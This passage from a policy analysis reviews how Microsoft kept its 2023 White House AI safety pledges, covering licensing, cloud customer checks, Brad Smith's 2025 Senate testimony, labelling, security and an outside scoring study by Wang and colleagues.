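This answers part of the objection. A start-up that adapts a modest model would need no licence, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would, and such companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders. The number of models covered might not stay small, because more developers will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. The regulator could keep raising the threshold, but then models that once seemed dangerous enough to license would become exempt without becoming any safer.

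The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can't check who uses the model, restrict what they do with it or withdraw it if monitoring reveals a danger. Developers of open models above the threshold would therefore find it nearly impossible to meet several of Microsoft's proposed conditions. Smith acknowledged in his September testimony that the effect on open-source models needed careful thought, but he did not propose an exemption or any other solution. For the most capable models, this seems to be the strongest argument against the plan as Microsoft described it.

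### What the government tried

Congress did not pass the Blumenthal-Hawley framework in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted a milder version of one part of pledge 8. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. The order set an initial threshold based on computing power, as Microsoft had suggested in May. The requirement ended when Trump rescinded the order.

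In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that was the closest the government came to pledge 9. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement resembles Microsoft's idea of reporting heavy computing use. Unlike pledge 9, the rule did not cover American customers.

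Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump then rescinded the order that was the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

### Smith's position in 2025

Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on AI competition with China. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), he asked for quicker permits, more electricians and more money for research. He did not mention licensing, customer checks or a registry, but the omission proves little by itself, since the hearing was about competitiveness.

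His spoken answers are more revealing. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attacking a failed California bill that he said would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration" (the DMV issues driving licences). Cruz then asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation.

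This is hard to reconcile with the licensing regime Smith had supported twenty months earlier. A licence that a company must obtain before it releases a model is a pre-approval requirement, and Smith himself had used the driving licence as an example. He may have meant only the broad, European-style rules that Cruz described, but he made no exception for the few highly capable models that pledge 8 covers. Smith never said that Microsoft was withdrawing the pledge, but he had at least softened his support for licensing and missed an obvious chance to defend it.

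His written answers to senators, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, support the same conclusion. Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether voluntary cybersecurity standards for large or high-risk models, and for the infrastructure that trained them, would help build trust. Smith said they would, and contrasted their flexibility with "prescriptive cybersecurity requirements". In 2023 he had wanted data centres to be licensed only if they met binding security requirements. Rosen had asked only about voluntary standards, so his agreement isn't surprising, but he introduced the unfavourable comparison with prescriptive requirements himself. He also supported CAISI, which does not license models.

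In his advice on exports, Smith kept the part of the data-centre plan that called for security standards. He wanted them for data centres that receive advanced American chips, mainly to keep the chips from reaching China. He opposed the limits on chip numbers that a Biden administration rule had set in January 2025 for countries such as Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, so it stood to gain if the limits were removed.

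The evidence on the other two pledges is weaker. Smith told the committee that he still supported labels for AI-made content, which was one of the three parts of pledge 9. He did not say whether he still wanted a law on customer checks or a national registry, but that does not show that he had changed his position. His answers also came too early to show what Microsoft thinks of the federal AI bills of 2026.

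### Microsoft's own customer checks

Pledge 9 commits Microsoft to supporting a law but sets no rules for how it treats its own customers. Two cases from its cloud business give some idea of what such a law could achieve.

In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling the access to people who made harmful images. Smith told the senators later that year that Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit brings such civil suits to disrupt crime that uses AI. Checking identities when customers sign up would not have stopped the group, because the credentials belonged to genuine customers. Monitoring for unusual activity, which banks must also do, might have stopped it.

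In the other case, Microsoft knew who the customer was. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and in September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

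In this case Microsoft knew who the customer was, but apparently did not know enough about what the customer was doing until journalists reported it. A bank can see its customers' transactions, while a cloud company often promises not to look at what its customers store. A KYC law for AI would therefore have to specify when a cloud company may, or must, look more closely, which Microsoft's 2023 proposals did not do.

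## Security, labelling and transparency pledges, and an outside score

Microsoft could keep most of its other nine pledges by joining an industry group, adding a feature or publishing a document, and it did many of these things quickly. It is usually harder to judge how much these steps achieved.

### Shared standards and threat information

The launch of the Frontier Model Forum met much of pledge 2, on evaluation standards, but Microsoft had also promised to involve the government. Microsoft later joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government institute convened.

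The standards themselves have come more slowly. In its October 2023 progress post, Microsoft listed contributions to the Forum's work on red teaming and to guidance on releasing foundation models safely. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company was working through the Forum on benchmarks for AI's hacking abilities and helping MLCommons, an engineering consortium, extend the AILuminate tests to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), use in several languages, and psychological risks in conversation. In the same post, Microsoft complains that nobody can assess progress properly while every organization measures AI risks in its own way, which suggests that the shared standards were still incomplete three years after the pledge.

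The four founding companies also pledged to update the White House at the end of 2023. Microsoft's closest public equivalent is its October 2023 paper for the UK summit. The pledge didn't require companies to publish the update, so Microsoft may have briefed officials privately.

Pledge 7 concerned sharing information on threats. In March 2025, about twenty months after the pledge, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This went further than Microsoft's cautiously worded explanation required. The members have good reason to keep what they share confidential, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much Microsoft has contributed.

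### Labels and security

Microsoft met Pledge 3's deadline of the end of 2023 early for at least one of the two products it had named. By October, it was attaching C2PA information to every picture from Bing Image Creator to disclose that AI had made it. The post doesn't mention the other product, Microsoft Designer. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft has since started watermarking speech from its "personal voice" feature, and that people can use a public tool to check the origin of images made with DALL-E through Azure. A well-known weakness of C2PA labels is that a screenshot of a labelled image doesn't carry the signed information.

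Security, the subject of pledge 6, is much harder to judge from outside. In October 2023 Microsoft said it had integrated its responsible AI rules into its Security Development Lifecycle, the steps its engineers must follow to build secure software, and had given them new guidance on AI-specific threats. In 2024 it told MIT Technology Review that it encrypts its model weights and tightly controls access to its highly capable models. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a stored copy, but it does much less against an employee who is allowed to decrypt them, which is why the White House also asked for programmes to detect insider threats.

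Microsoft's wider security record gives some reason for caution. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, judged the company's security culture inadequate after examining how Chinese hackers had broken into American officials' Microsoft email accounts in 2023. The break-in began before the July pledges and didn't involve model weights, but Microsoft is responsible for protecting both its email services and its model weights.

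### Promises to customers and researchers

Pledge 4 commits Microsoft to implementing the NIST framework and attesting to customers that it has done so. Redmond Channel Partner (2023) reported that Microsoft had already promised customers this attestation in June 2023, when it announced an AI Assurance Program without yet describing the details. Microsoft seems to have followed through on implementation, since it organized its 2024 transparency report around the framework's four functions.

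There is little evidence for the second part. An attestation, unlike a general public report, is a formal statement that a customer could rely on in an audit or a dispute. Microsoft's announcements of its 2025 and 2026 reports don't mention an attestation. Microsoft does have certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. This may be worth more to some customers because independent auditors carry out the certification, but it is a different standard from the one Microsoft named.

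Pledge 10 covers product documentation and notices to users. For Phi-4, a small language model that Microsoft released in December 2024, Wang and colleagues found public descriptions of its capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but no discussion of its effects on society. They did not check whether Microsoft tells people they are dealing with AI, since the White House text doesn't include that.

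In Pledge 11, Microsoft promised academics more access to foundation models. In September 2023 it made grants to 125 new projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries through its Accelerate Foundation Models Research programme. The projects covered AI safety, useful applications and scientific discovery. Microsoft's update on the grants gave no spending figures, so it is hard to say how much the programme grew. Still, a round of that size two months after the pledge is good evidence that the company acted on it.

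Microsoft clearly kept Pledge 12, which was only to "explore" joining the National AI Research Resource pilot. When the National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, Microsoft was one of the partners and offered $20 million in Azure computing credits.

### The annual reports

Microsoft has published three transparency reports, in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026. This is one of the clearest cases of Microsoft keeping a promise, although the gaps of thirteen and fifteen months are a little long for an annual report.

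The reports have become less useful for checking the other pledges. In the foreword to the first, Microsoft said it was delivering on its July 2023 commitment to report every year. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), the post introducing the second, doesn't mention the July pledges, and neither does Microsoft's post on the third. Both posts describe relevant work, but readers have to match it to particular pledges themselves. For example, Hutson and Crampton write that Microsoft's reviews and red teaming before release covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service in 2024 and every Phi model.

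Microsoft did this matching itself in its October 2023 paper, noting at the start of each section which commitments it addressed. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies copy it.

### The Wang study

The most thorough outside check is the 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple.

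They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. The commitment on weight security, for instance, became three: secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. They then wrote a test for each indicator. For example, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks to get the point for "empowering" that team.

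The study used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Its authors collected the main documents by hand and used an AI search service to look for more. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 22 points out of 30, or 73.3%. That put it fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). Microsoft earned every point for flaw reporting and labelling, and two of the three for weight security, which tied it with OpenAI and Anthropic. It did worst on red teaming, with one point out of three.

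The ranking depends partly on how the indicators are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and flaw reporting has only two, so the overall score gives public reporting more weight. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would score about 74% and Google about 72%, and Microsoft would move up to third.

The table lists the eight points Microsoft missed. The last column is a judgement based on events after the study's cut-off date.

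| Missed indicator | Why Microsoft got no point | Would it get the point now? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | It described building the capacity, but not whether outside experts had tested its models | Probably: outside vendors tested MAI-Thinking-1 |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | Its PyRIT testing framework did not cover autonomy or self-replication | Probably not: the MAI-Thinking-1 tests left out dangerous capabilities and tool use |
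| Sharing information with government | It disclosed no channel for non-public information about its own models | Probably: it signed an agreement with CAISI in 2026 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | It described none for Phi or its AI services | Only if it has described one since |
| Reporting safety evaluations | The Phi-4 report had results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Possibly: the MAI-Thinking-1 report covers refusals in this area, but not capabilities |
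| Reporting on societal risks | The scorers found no evidence | Unclear |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | It had a responsible AI council, but showed no evidence of empowering such a team | Unclear |
| Helping citizens understand AI | A video series with the comedian Trevor Noah was a one-off | Unclear: no company got this point |

The government indicator is the most likely to change. Wang and colleagues gave that point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models. With that point and the one for outside red teaming, Microsoft would score 24 out of 30, matching Anthropic's 2024 score. Other companies may have improved too, so this is weak evidence of where Microsoft would rank today.

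### Conflicting averages

The paper by Wang and colleagues gives inconsistent figures for the mean score. The abstract puts it at 54% in the conference version and 53% in the latest version, dated 24 September 2025. The main text gives 53.3%, but the sixteen scores it lists average 52.5%.

Most of the difference comes from Palantir. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points for weight security by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The score chart includes these points, but the list in the text seems to leave them out. They also explain a larger discrepancy in the average score for weight security, which is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the text. The lower average leaves out Palantir's points, so eleven companies score zero instead of ten. It is the better guide to how companies protect their weights, since Palantir did not get its points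 for protecting any.

None of this affects Microsoft's 22 points, which match the itemized list in the appendix.

### How much the score can tell

Wang and colleagues state that they measured what companies disclose, so a company with an excellent but secret programme against insider threats would get a zero for it. Scores could also be too high, which is at least as serious a problem in Microsoft's case. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so evidence such as the account of the Bing tests in India could not lower a score. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

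Companies could earn some points just by joining an organization. All 16 got one for joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Microsoft got two more for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. But the study's evidence ends three months before the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement, and Wang and colleagues cite no specific exchange involving Microsoft. They report that the Forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%, a gap they call striking. Up to 6.7 percentage points of that gap may come from counting Forum membership.

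Small differences between companies also mean little. On yes-or-no questions, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers' 75.6% agreement is only about halfway between guessing and full agreement. They initially disagreed on 117 points, or about seven per company. Microsoft finished one point behind Google and two ahead of Amazon and Meta. If the scorers had resolved a few disagreements differently in discussion, the order could have changed, although Microsoft would very likely still have finished well above the average.

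Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, using Phi-4 for Microsoft. But most people who used Microsoft's AI at the end of 2024 were using OpenAI's models inside Copilot or Azure. The score therefore provides little information about how Microsoft tested and documented its most widely used AI products.

The White House commitments on red teaming, weight security and public reporting also may not have applied to Phi-4. Microsoft designed it as a small, efficient model, so the July 2023 scope clause probably excluded it. Five of Microsoft's eight misses fall under those three commitments, and none of the five would be a broken promise on Microsoft's apparent reading of the clause. Wang and colleagues relied partly on the broader September wording, under which the misses are more serious.

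The 30 indicators come from the White House text alone. Microsoft could therefore earn no points for the NIST attestation, the research resource, the annual report as such or its support for new laws, and dropping all of its own additions would not have lowered its score.

### Two reviews from 2024

A year earlier, for the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Microsoft cited the encryption of its model weights and its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. According to Wang and colleagues, the review found progress on red teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, flaw reporting and public reporting. The magazine relied mainly on short answers from the companies, so it could not check much of what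 Microsoft told it.

Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI and democracy at the University of Michigan, saw some good practices in the companies' products. But she thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He told the publication that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text explicitly mentions. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be an early sign of the same danger. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

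Wang and colleagues later marked Microsoft down for the same gap, based on PyRIT, a red-teaming framework Microsoft had released to the public. This doesn't prove that Microsoft's own testers never test for self-replication, since they may look for risks that the public framework leaves out. Still, two separate reviews found no sign that they did, and Microsoft could have settled the matter by stating in any of its reports whether they had.

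The two assessments differ most on bug bounties. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks because it had launched a bounty for AI flaws and another for Copilot. Stein-Perlman agreed that Microsoft technically met the commitment, but told Transformer that the programme excluded jailbreaks and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. These are among the flaws that matter most for safety.
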